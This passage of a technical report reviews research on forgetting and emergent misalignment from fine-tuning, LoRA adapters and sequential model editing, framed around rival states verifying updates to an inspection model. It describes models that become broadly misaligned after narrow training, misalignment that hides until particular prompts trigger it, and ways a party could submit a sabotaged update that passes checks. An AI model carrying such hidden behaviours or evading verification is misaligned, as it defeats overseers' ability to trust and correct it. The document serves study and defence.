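where x ranges over the inputs that the original training data send into the matrix. ΔWx is again the shift in the matrix's output, so an update does little damage if it acts along directions that the old inputs rarely use. The original optimizer shaped those inputs, and in this model an update from the same family of optimizers suits them better. LoRA's structure generally prevents it from matching them as well.

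Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-2-7B and full fine-tuning did better again, but they tested that model only on maths, where Biderman and colleagues had already found that full fine-tuning could have the better trade-off. Their tests on code and on following instructions used only GPT-2-small. They showed that well-tuned full fine-tuning can beat LoRA on both counts, but not that it usually does in large models. Experiments in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also support the point about learning rates. Models with 6 million weights learned English and then Spanish, and lowering the learning rate in the second stage reduced forgetting up to a point, beyond which it only slowed training.

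Two comparisons from October 2026 are relevant to the dispute but do not settle it. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared six types of adapter, tuning the learning rate for each and repeating each run three times. Standard LoRA forgot least in nine of twelve settings: four of six in maths, both in programming, and three of four in which an image generator learned to draw a particular cat. The study did not include full fine-tuning, so it does not answer the objection. It also provides an example of the problem. With the smallest adapters on Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA got its best maths score in development at a high learning rate, and it then forgot more than any of the other five types.

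Li and colleagues also tried to reverse the forgetting by restoring each matrix's strongest original directions. For all six types, this reduced forgetting more than restoring weaker ones. With LoRA, it lowered maths accuracy by about one point in Qwen2.5-7B but 27 points in Llama-3.1-8B. This repair was much broader than shrinking a single intruder, and the results suggest that engineers can't always remove the forgetting and keep the new skill.

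The other comparison, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026), is closer to the inspection model because it trained classifiers to judge whether a user's request was safe. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2–3 points more accurate than LoRA. On one of the two models, both methods' learning rates were then chosen by the same search, and the gap closed. The comparison measured learning and not forgetting, but it shows how easily the choice of learning rate can create a difference between the methods.

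If State A says it chose an adapter to limit forgetting, State B can reasonably ask to also see results from full fine-tuning at several lower learning rates.

### Supervised and reinforcement training

The training signal also affects how much a model's other behaviour changes. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights on maths or programming. They measured 15 aspects of behaviour that the training did not target, such as refusing harmful requests, answering truthfully and accepting correction. Supervised training shifted the measures by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and reinforcement learning by 1.53. The supervised shifts were improvements about as often as losses, but even an unrequested improvement is a change that State B has not approved.

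For two of the models, Elcock and colleagues added a penalty to the supervised training for KL divergence from the original model. The strongest penalty cut the average shift from 4.68 to 2.29 points. It reduced both harmful and helpful changes.

The main comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the training signal, because the supervised runs used learning rates two to four times higher than the reinforcement learning runs, which also had a small KL penalty. Each result comes from a single run.

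*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) addresses the first of these problems by training dozens of models with different settings and comparing the frontiers of new-skill performance against old-test performance. Even without an explicit KL penalty, reinforcement learning improved the new skill on maths, science questions and software tool use with almost no loss on old tests, while supervised training lost a good deal.

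The paper explains the difference with a small experiment on handwritten digits. The model had to show whether a digit was odd or even by answering with a digit, and any even digit was a correct answer for an even one. In supervised training, the labels imposed one arbitrary choice among the correct answers. In reinforcement learning, any correct answer earned the reward, so the model tended to settle on one it was already likely to give. The supervised model had to move further from its starting point to reach the same accuracy, and it forgot more of an unrelated skill, recognising clothes.

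KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. Measures of weight change accounted for only 34–58% in the digit experiment, and rank did not predict forgetting because every method produced full-rank changes. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the supervised model on the correct labels closest to its existing preferences, it forgot less than the reinforcement model. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from staying close to the original model's answers, which supervised training can also do.

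This advantage may be small for State A's correction. If "storage facility" is the only acceptable label for an image, both methods have to move the model towards the same answer. In a related theoretical analysis of a simple classifier, *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) finds that correct supervised examples cause extra forgetting when they also teach an arbitrary preference among equivalent answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) uses another simplified model to show that supervised training can forget less than reinforcement learning when the original model's answers cluster around a single peak. Reinforcement learning forgets less when there are several peaks, which the paper considers more like a real language model.

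State B could use KL divergence on the new task as a check, measuring it on facility images without revealing its launcher tests. But the link between divergence and forgetting was observed in ordinary training, and State A could deliberately keep divergence small on facility images while damaging launcher recognition. Even in honest training, divergence doesn't fully predict forgetting, according to *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026). In that paper's comparison on one 3-billion-weight model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind older abilities but learned the new task more slowly.

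Evidence is mixed on how much forgetting reinforcement learning itself causes. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a negligible loss of instruction-following after reinforcement learning. But Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found that a model can lose solutions even while it keeps training on the same fixed set of problems. As the model changes, it tries different answers, and the set of problems it can still learn from changes too.

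To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues collected the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them as supervised examples, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six comparisons. In one comparison, a Llama model learned to program, and its average gain, measured at each problem's best point in training, was 41.8 percentage points. By the end it had lost 12.4 of those points, leaving a net gain of 29.4, and a reviewer who saw only the net gain would miss the loss. With shuffled examples, the model lost only 4.3 points. Mixing earlier successes back into the training reduced forgetting in both these supervised runs and reinforcement learning.

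### What the word "adapter" tells a reviewer

State B can't assume that a model trained with an adapter has forgotten less than it would have under full fine-tuning, because the type of adapter makes a large difference to forgetting. When Li and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B to program, standard LoRA raised its error in predicting ordinary text by 0.011. PiSSA, a variant that starts by training the strongest directions of the original matrix, raised it by 0.043, about four times as much.

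State A should therefore disclose the adapter type, the rank, the matrices it changes and the scaling factor α. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared α = 8 with the common choice of twice the rank and found equal accuracy on the new task, but much more forgetting with α = 8. State B also needs the learning rate and how it changed during training, the number of steps, and the optimizers used for the update and for the original model. It needs to know whether the training was supervised or used reinforcement learning, how strong any KL penalty was, and the order of the examples. It should also know whether State A merged earlier adapters first.

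The number format also matters, because the same training could look narrow or broad depending on the format in which changed weights are counted. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning seemed to leave many weights untouched only because a coarse format, bfloat16, rounded small changes away. In a finer format, the model performed identically but no longer had untouched weights.

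Published research often omits details of this kind. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that introduced or compared adapter methods. Only nine clearly documented repeated runs, and the resulting uncertainty, for both the new method and its main rival. Only seven clearly documented choosing each method's learning rate from at least three options on separate data. The number of runs also matters for State B's security, because State A could train twenty adapters that recognise the new facility equally well and submit the one that is worst at finding launchers. It could do this without doing anything unusual in the run it declares.

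## Experiments on narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Unlike forgetting, which removes abilities, emergent misalignment adds harmful behaviour. It is also harder to test for, because State B would not know what to check.

### A model trained to write insecure code

The best-known case is an experiment that Betley, Warncke and colleagues released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The answers never mentioned the flaws, according to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), which later reused the data.

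Betley and colleagues then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and agreement with human values. A coherent answer that scored below 30 on values counted as misaligned. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0% from the original GPT-4o, according to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能* (2026). Some answers gave violent advice or said that AI should enslave humanity. The model had also learned its narrow task and wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

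*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two control experiments that help to explain the result. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and it mattered whether the examples gave an innocent reason for them.

Training on data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in GPT-4o by training the model on wrong advice in eight subjects, including law, science and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also misaligned another OpenAI model, o3-mini. Even harmless data can have this effect.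 Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, misaligned a model by training it to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

State A's correction is meant to teach a true label from true examples, and the controls suggest that such training carries little risk of this kind. Wrong labels are the greater worry, especially subtle ones that a human reviewer could miss, but a few may not be enough to cause misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt report that Wang and colleagues had to make about 25% of health answers wrong, and about 75% of code answers, before misalignment appeared. Those thresholds come from one language model, so they are only a rough guide for satellite images.

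### Misalignment from a rank-1 adapter

Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that a minimal update can be enough to cause broad misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that the effect persists even when the whole update is a single rank-1 adapter. In a companion paper, Soligo and colleagues compared the internal activity of such a model with its behaviour. They found a pattern of activity that caused misalignment when they added it to the original model and reduced misalignment when they removed it from the trained model.

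Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-1 experiment by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights, on risky financial advice. Their adapter also misaligned the model. Its rank r was 1, the lowest possible, but they followed Turner and colleagues in setting α to 256, so the scaling factor α/r was also 256. A rule that limited the rank but not α would have allowed this update.

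### The same data with two methods

These experiments show that a small update can cause broad misalignment, but not whether a larger one would have caused less. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 insecure examples, once with a rank-32 adapter on every linear layer and once with full fine-tuning. As a control, they repeated both runs on 6,000 secure answers to the same requests. Each model answered the eight questions 100 times.

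The researchers repeated the comparison with five random seeds, which set the random parts of a training run. The table gives the percentage of all answers that were misaligned.

| Seed | LoRA, insecure | LoRA, secure | Full, insecure | Full, secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.75% | 0.25% | 0.12% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 5.12% | 0.12% | 0.62% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 5.50% | 0.00% | 0.75% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 2.88% | 0.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
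| 4 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In Drake and Eberstadt's main result, which pools seeds 1 to 4, the rate was 3.41% with LoRA and 0.34% with full fine-tuning. But in seed 4 the LoRA adapter had no effect. State A could honestly run the same recipe twice and get one model with broad misalignment and one without, which is another reason to test the exact version submitted.

The tenfold figure probably overstates the difference. After full fine-tuning, the model answered most of the questions with computer code, which the scoring did not count as misaligned. In seed 0 it gave only 87 coherent prose answers, one of them misaligned. That sample is too small to rule out a true rate of about 6%, which was the adapter's rate among its prose answers. A full fine-tuning run at half the learning rate gives a better comparison because it produced 429 coherent prose answers. Seven of those (1.6%)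 were misaligned, which is still only about a quarter of the rate for the adapter, trained at the same learning rate.

Drake and Eberstadt also checked whether the learning rate explained the difference. When they trained the adapter with the same software and learning rate as their main full fine-tuning run, 3.50% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.12% for the full fine-tuning run. None of the five full fine-tuning recipes they tried produced more than seven misaligned answers out of 800.

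### Rank and learning rate together

Within LoRA, a higher rank at first seemed to be safer. At the main learning rate, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt had predicted that rank 1 would be worse than rank 64 at every learning rate. It was not:

| Learning rate | Rank 1 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 0.0% | 5.1% |
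| 0.00001 | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.00003 | 3.8% | 0.6% |

At the lowest learning rate, the rank-1 adapter picked up neither the insecure code nor the misalignment, while the rank-64 adapter learned to write insecure code and was misaligned about as often as the rank-32 adapter in the main comparison. Every rank-64 adapter also fitted the training data more closely than any rank-1 adapter. Drake and Eberstadt therefore attribute the pattern to the combination of rank and learning rate, which determines how far training goes. The two states could not prevent the effect by requiring a high rank, because high-rank training produced it even at the lowest learning rate.

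Each figure in this table comes from one seed, and results from the five seeds at rank 32 ranged from 0.12% to 5.50%. Smaller models also did not show the fall in misalignment as rank increased. In the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, insecure code caused misalignment in at most about 2% of answers at every rank. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a contrary result from Gulati and Raval, in which a model that handles images and text became steadily more misaligned as its adapter grew.

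Changing the data had a larger effect than changing the method. Drake and Eberstadt trained the same 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice, and 22.1% of its answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning and 25.1% after LoRA. With good medical advice, the rates were 1.0% and 0.25%. These are also single-seed results, but the gap between good and bad advice is far too large to be due to chance. Full fine-tuning seems to protect against one kind of bad data in one model, so State B could not rely on it in other cases.

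### Why a smaller update might spread further

The leading explanation involves personas, which are types of character that a language model can imitate because it was trained on so much text by and about such people. At each layer, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers find a direction by taking the difference between the average activations behind misaligned and aligned answers. Steering means adding this direction to the activations or subtracting it from them.

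Wang and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into separate features. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after training on bad advice, then steered the model with the top 1,000. They called the most powerful one the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. They had trained the autoencoder on activations from the kind of text GPT-4o first learned from, so the direction probably existed before the harmful training.

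Drake and Eberstadt use this to explain their own results. Training rewards any change that makes insecure code more likely. A malicious character would write insecure code, so training rewards shifting the whole model towards one, and even a low-rank update has room for that shift. The character then also appears in answers about money or politics. A larger update has room to learn the coding habit separately, so the shift would not make insecure code any more likely.

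Several of Drake and Eberstadt's measurements fit this account. Before training, steering the model towards the persona reduced its error on insecure code more than on secure code, while steering in a random direction made almost no difference. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, steering towards the persona barely changed the error. The adapter's weight changes were concentrated on the persona direction at 3.7 times the level expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. When they added the persona direction to a model that had not been trained on the insecure code, 2.8% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction.

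Other measurements fit less well. The concentration of weight changes disappeared when the researchers used a persona direction built without any of their own test answers. Because rank and the extent of training varied together, they could not show that a lack of capacity was the cause. They add that a model of any capacity becomes broadly harmful by learning bad medical advice because such advice is closer to general harmfulness than insecure code is. That is plausible, but their direct measure of this distance barely separated the two datasets.

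Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They measured the distance between each test question and the training data in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training data tended to draw more harmful answers after training (average rank correlation −0.73). They found no such pattern when they instead instructed a model to play an evil character. They also rewrote medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content. This reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% across the converted datasets.

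They also found that directions from different datasets are not interchangeable. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. By contrast, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found persona features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and they traced the features to web stories about villains and domination.

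The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Drake and Eberstadt also found that the directions from code, medical, financial and sports advice overlap only partly. There may be a family of harmful directions, and the training data may determine which of them a model picks up. If so, State B could check for movement along known persona directions as an early warning, but finding no movement along one of them would not show that an update is safe.

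### How robust the effect is

Rao and colleagues question whether the phenomenon is as solid as earlier papers suggest. They trained their model on risky financial advice, then on prudent advice, then on risky advice again. The first phase misaligned the model, and only 40 prudent examples sharply reduced the misalignment. The second round of risky advice then had little effect, but the prudent answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again.

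They conclude that the effect is brittle and depends on superficial features of the data. Their experiment is stronger evidence against the apparent immunity than against the misalignment, which they reproduced with rank-1 and rank-32 adapters. This result is bad for State B because a repaired model that looks safe may still be easy to misalign again with the next update.

The effect also varies greatly between models. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets with rank-32 adapters and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the average shift was 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 in Llama-3.3-70B and only 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models shifted least. Qwen3.8-27B may have shifted so little partly because of its unusual design, since the adapter left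 a major component untouched in 48 of its 64 layers. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so the study did not measure how much results vary between seeds.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied where misalignment spreads. They wrote a harmful training set for each of the 12 combinations of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They trained a model on each set and tested it on all 12 combinations. Misalignment spread more readily to a new subject than to a new task. For example, a model trained on harmful tutoring in medicine would tend to be more misaligned when tutoring in finance than when summarising medical texts.

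None of these studies tested an image classifier, and a model that can only choose between labels cannot recommend violence. But if the same pattern held, training a classifier on wrong labels for storage facilities would most likely affect how it labels other objects, including mobile launchers, so State B should check those other labels first.

Askin and colleagues also misaligned one copy of a model and used it to teach a clean copy. In one version, the clean copy wrote its own answers to harmless questions, and the misaligned copy supplied only the probability it would have given to each word. The clean copy still became misaligned. State B could read every training example from such an update and find nothing wrong. It would also need to know whether State A had used another model to write or score the training data, and would need access to that model.

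### Preventing the effect and reversing it

Tan and colleagues' remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples telling the model to show the unwanted trait. In their simplest demonstration, the training answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, and the model learned to use capitals but answered in English. They suggest that because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced misalignment from insecure code and two other datasets.

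Drake and Eberstadt tried a milder version that presented the insecure code as a security exercise the user had requested. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0.0%, and runs with two other seeds also produced none in 800 answers. But the model also learned less of the narrow task, with insecure code falling from 28% to 10% of its working code. If an honest update used this method, the parties would have to check that the model had still learned the intended correction.

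Inoculation can also leave misalignment that appears only with certain prompts. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model, although they had never trained it with those words. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which some remedies hid misalignment until a particular context triggered it. State B should therefore test an inoculated model with the training instruction, variations on it, and the exact prompt the two states will use in service.

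Steering during training gave mixed results. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona direction from the activations while training an adapter on insecure code, misalignment fell from about 5% to about 1% across three seeds. They then steered full fine-tuning on bad medical advice away from the persona, and misalignment rose from 19.2% to 28.4% in one model and from 24.2% to 49.7% in a 7-billion-weight model. Steering away from a random direction did not increase misalignment in either model.

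Their explanation is that training compensated for the steering by pushing the weights further towards the persona, and the extra push remained when the steering stopped. They think this happens with medical advice because the persona is part of what the model has to learn, not just a shortcut. That may be right, but the code and medical experiments also differed in how they trained the model and how they suppressed the direction. In any case, State A could add this safeguard in good faith and make the model worse.

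Further training on good data is simpler. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. Askin and colleagues found that good data from almost any of their 12 combinations worked, even when it did not match the harmful data. Rao and colleagues' results are a reason to match the length and format of the good and bad examples before trusting such a repair. Two rival states would also have to approve each repair as another update. If they still have the baseline, discarding the bad update is safer.

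### Testing only what the update was meant to change

Showing the new model some storage facilities, the natural way to check State A's correction, could miss changes in its other behaviour. At the main learning rate in Drake and Eberstadt's adapter experiments, 10.3% of the working code from the rank-1 model was insecure, compared with 10.2% from the rank-64 model. The rank-1 model was misaligned eight times as often on unrelated questions, so a reviewer who tested only coding would have wrongly judged the two updates equivalent.

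A few extra questions would not be enough to detect misalignment reliably. If 3.41% of a model's answers are misaligned, a sample of 20 has an even chance of containing none. The choice of questions also matters. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, models trained on insecure code scored an average of zero on Betley and colleagues' eight questions but shifted by 0.18 on discrimination. Among pairs of trained models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the behaviours tested separately.

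The model's settings can also hide a change. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice that was 75% harmful and 25% correct. The tests measured, among other things, how often it turned down resources or powers that its task did not require. With reasoning switched on, it turned them down almost as often as a version trained only on correct advice, and the difference of 1.2 percentage points could easily be chance. With reasoning switched off, the same weights turned them down 30 percentage points less often.

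Kaplan also measured how small a shift such tests can detect. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, and reasoning switched on, the tests could reliably detect a shift of about 3 points. With reasoning off, the answers varied more and the smallest detectable shift was at least twice as large. Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many questions.

State B would learn more by also asking for a control update, trained with the same recipe on images whose labels both sides had checked. Kaplan, Domingues and colleagues, and Drake and Eberstadt all used such controls to separate the effect of bad data from the effect of training itself. If the proposed update changed launcher labels and the control did not, State B would have reason to suspect the data. It would need several runs of each update, because results can vary between seeds as much as Drake and Eberstadt's did.

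## Experiments with thousands of successive model edits

Model editing gives a reviewer a very short description of a change, just one question and its new answer. If the two states used it for every factual correction, they could approve hundreds of edits over the life of a treaty. Researchers have tested what happens to language models after thousands of edits.

### How an edit stores one fact

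CounterFact, a standard test set for editing, contains 21,919 deliberately unlikely statements, so a model can't get them right from what it already knows. In one about the French actress Danielle Darrieux, an unedited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and the edit should make it answer "English".

Engineers first locate the fact using causal tracing, which measures how strongly the activations at each word and layer influence the answer. The influence usually peaks in a fairly early layer, at the end of the subject's name, here "Darrieux".

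Each layer contains a pair of matrices, and editing methods treat the second as a memory. The first matrix turns the activations for "Darrieux" into a list of numbers called a key, k. The second, W₀, turns the key into another list, the value W₀k, which later layers use to produce "French". Engineers search for a different value, v, that makes the model answer "English". The edit has to add the difference, r = v − W₀k, to the original value.

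It also has to leave other memories alone. Engineers collect keys K₀ and values V₀ from a sample of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles, and look for the change Δ that minimises

λ₁ × ‖(W₀ + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂ × ‖(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

K and V hold the keys and new values of the edited facts. The first term is the error on the new facts, the second is the disturbance to the old ones, and the two λ's set their relative importance. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the answer without a training run:

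Δ = λ₁RKᵀ(λ₁KKᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

R holds the gaps. For a single fact, Δ has rank 1. The second term protects only what the sample represents, so State B would want the sample to include text about launchers.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best-known editing methods are all versions of this problem. ROME (2022) edits one fact in one layer and corresponds to an infinitely large λ₁, which forces the matrix to return the new value exactly. MEMIT (2023) balances the two terms, changes several layers and can store thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit (2025) corresponds to an infinitely large λ₂, which confines the change to directions that the old keys don't use.

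### Gradual damage, then collapse

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli made up to 1,000 successive CounterFact edits to GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, and to the smaller GPT2-XL. They used four random sets of facts and never edited the same subject twice. With ROME, almost every new edit succeeded at first, but the model was slowly losing earlier edits, related facts about other subjects, and some of its ability at ordinary language tasks such as judging sentiment.

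Then a single "disabling edit" broke the model. It lost almost all the earlier edits and could no longer do the language tasks, and new edits stopped working. The decline began after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the run. MEMIT went through the same two phases.

On average, a disabling edit left the layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as a normal edit did, so a limit on the norm would probably have caught it. The gradual losses are a harder problem for State B, because every edit in that phase passes the obvious test of whether it worked.

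AlphaEdit withstands more successive edits because it also protects the keys of earlier edits. But when Liu and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct one fact at a time, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits. Storing 10,000 facts in one joint calculation still worked, so the number of facts was not the main problem.

### Teacher forcing and inflated scores

Many of the early success rates were also too high. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on questions that a model had answered wrongly, making each edit to a fresh copy. Earlier tests had reported success rates of about 96%, but edited copies of Llama-2-7B-chat answered correctly 38.5% of the time on average. The rate was 58.5% for ROME, 55.2% for MEMIT and 1.2% for GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits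 to the same model, average success fell to about 10%.

Much of the inflation came from teacher forcing. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Under teacher forcing, the test supplies the correct earlier tokens in place of the model's own. For example, one edit is meant to teach a model that Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. If the model begins its answer with "Walter", the test marks that word wrong but replaces it with "Horacio" before the model predicts the next word. If the model then adds "Coppola", it gets half marks, even though it would not have produced "Horacio Coppola" on its own.

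The older tests also cut each answer off at the length of the correct one, so they missed cases where a model gave the right name and then continued with wrong information. They asked the same bare question that the engineers had used for the edit. Putting task instructions before the question lowered GRACE's score on Llama-3-8B from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing still in place. ROME's score fell only from 98.5% to 93.0%.

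### New answers that leave the old fact in place

An edited model can give the new answer and still contain the old fact. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit and two newer editors, RLEdit and UltraEdit. They scored the written answers with and without teacher forcing, then gave the model a multiple-choice question that offered both the old answer and the new one.

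| Editor | New answer, teacher forcing | New answer, written freely | New answer, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

RLEdit and UltraEdit mostly changed the model's written answers and had little effect on which answers it chose. AlphaEdit did much better, but it also disturbed unrelated answers the most. Its edits were also easy to override, as the model chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time when the prompt included a passage supporting the old one.

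Gu and colleagues then edited each fact to a false answer and back again. The AlphaEdit model chose the true answer 79.4% of the time after the first round, but only 56.8% of the time after the third, which was meant to restore the same true answers. If the states regret an edit, making the opposite edit may not undo it.

Edited models can also fail on negated prompts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods. After MEMIT edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer to 98.2% of CounterFact prompts of the form "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", but also to 69.4% of the same prompts ending in "is not". The problem is not universal, since the rate for the negated prompts was only 6.2% on one of the four datasets, and language models often handle negation badly without any editing. But a true-or-false test gave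 similar evidence of weakness. A Qwen2.5-7B model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 93.4% of the time, yet judged the matching statement true only 37.3% of the time.

Liu, Xu and colleagues suspect that editing ties the new answer to the subject's name, and that the words between the two have little effect. State B could check for this with little effort by adding negated, true-or-false and multiple-choice questions to its tests of each edit.

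### How fast the weights can grow

A model still works after one joint calculation edits 10,000 facts, but not after 10,000 separate edits. To explain why, Liu and colleagues compare how far the weights can move under three kinds of editing.

Plain ROME and MEMIT ignore earlier edits when they calculate a new one. The greatest possible norm of the weights then grows in proportion to the number of edits, t. AlphaEdit and similar methods add the earlier keys to the set they protect, which slows the growth to the logarithm of t. But they still add the whole gap r each time, even if earlier edits have already shifted the value for that key. The third kind is a new rule that subtracts this existing shift:

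Δ_new = Δ_old + λ₁(r − Δ_old k)kᵀA⁻¹

A is the bracketed matrix in the earlier formula and covers every edit so far. Under this rule, the norm stays below a constant no matter how many edits the parties make.

Liu and colleagues use a memory with a single weight to show that these limits can't be tightened. Every key equals 1, and every edit asks for the same increase of 1 over the original value. The total change to the weight is then:

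| Edits | Ignoring earlier edits | Protecting earlier keys | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6.5 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 1.00 |

This is a worst case, because every edit pushes the weights in the same direction. The limits also assume that keys and gaps stay bounded. As a model nears collapse, its distorted weights produce larger keys and gaps, so real weights can grow faster than the first two limits suggest. The new rule avoids this by always measuring keys and gaps on the original model.

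### A model the parties can rebuild from a list

The new rule gives exactly the result of applying all the edits at once to the original model. That is easiest to see from an equivalent form:

W = W₀ + BA⁻¹

A = λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ + λ₁ × (sum of kkᵀ over all edits)

B = λ₁ × (sum of rkᵀ over all edits)

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the current model depends only on the approved baseline, the protected sample, the settings and the list of approved edits. State B can repeat the calculation from the baseline and the list, then compare the result with the model in service. It does not need to know the order of the edits or trust any intermediate version.

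If the states discover that an approved edit was wrong, they can remove it just as easily by deleting it from the list and recalculating. This gives them the model they would have had if they had never approved the edit. In the earlier adapter example, by contrast, removing the March adapter cleanly meant retraining the June adapter.

Order independence also means that a newer edit doesn't overrule an older one. Suppose the parties approve an edit in March to make the model call a named building a warehouse, and another in June to make it call the same building a storage facility. The two edits have nearly the same key, and the formula gives them equal weight, so the model gets a value between the two. To prevent this, the parties would have to delete the March entry when they approve its replacement.

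The list should contain the facts in words, and each state should calculate the target values itself. A target value consists of thousands of numbers, which State A could alter to do more than the sentence describes. Recalculating is feasible, since finding the keys and values for 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B took about eight hours on one graphics processor.

Rounding errors can make successive edits give a different result from a joint edit. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, recalculating from the original weights matched the joint edit, with 91.3% success. A faster version, which updates the previous result at each step, reached only 81.2% because rounding errors accumulated. Even with recalculation from the original weights, adding the same terms in a different order can change the last digits and therefore the hash, so the parties should also agree on a fixed order of addition.

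### Ten thousand edits to Qwen3-8B

The main experiments with the new rule use MEMIT's version of the least-squares problem and add one fact from CounterFact per step. MMLU is a general knowledge test.

| Edits | Success | Reworded questions | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 70.5% |

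The model did not collapse. All the MMLU scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of about 200 questions, so a two-point fall would be only four questions. Liu and colleagues report no error bars. Still, between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, the norm of the weights grew by 25% in one of the five edited layers and by 4–12% in the others.

After 1,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to only about half of the reworded questions. On ZsRE, a set of questions and answers drawn from Wikipedia, it gave the new answer to 84.5% of reworded questions after 10,000 edits.

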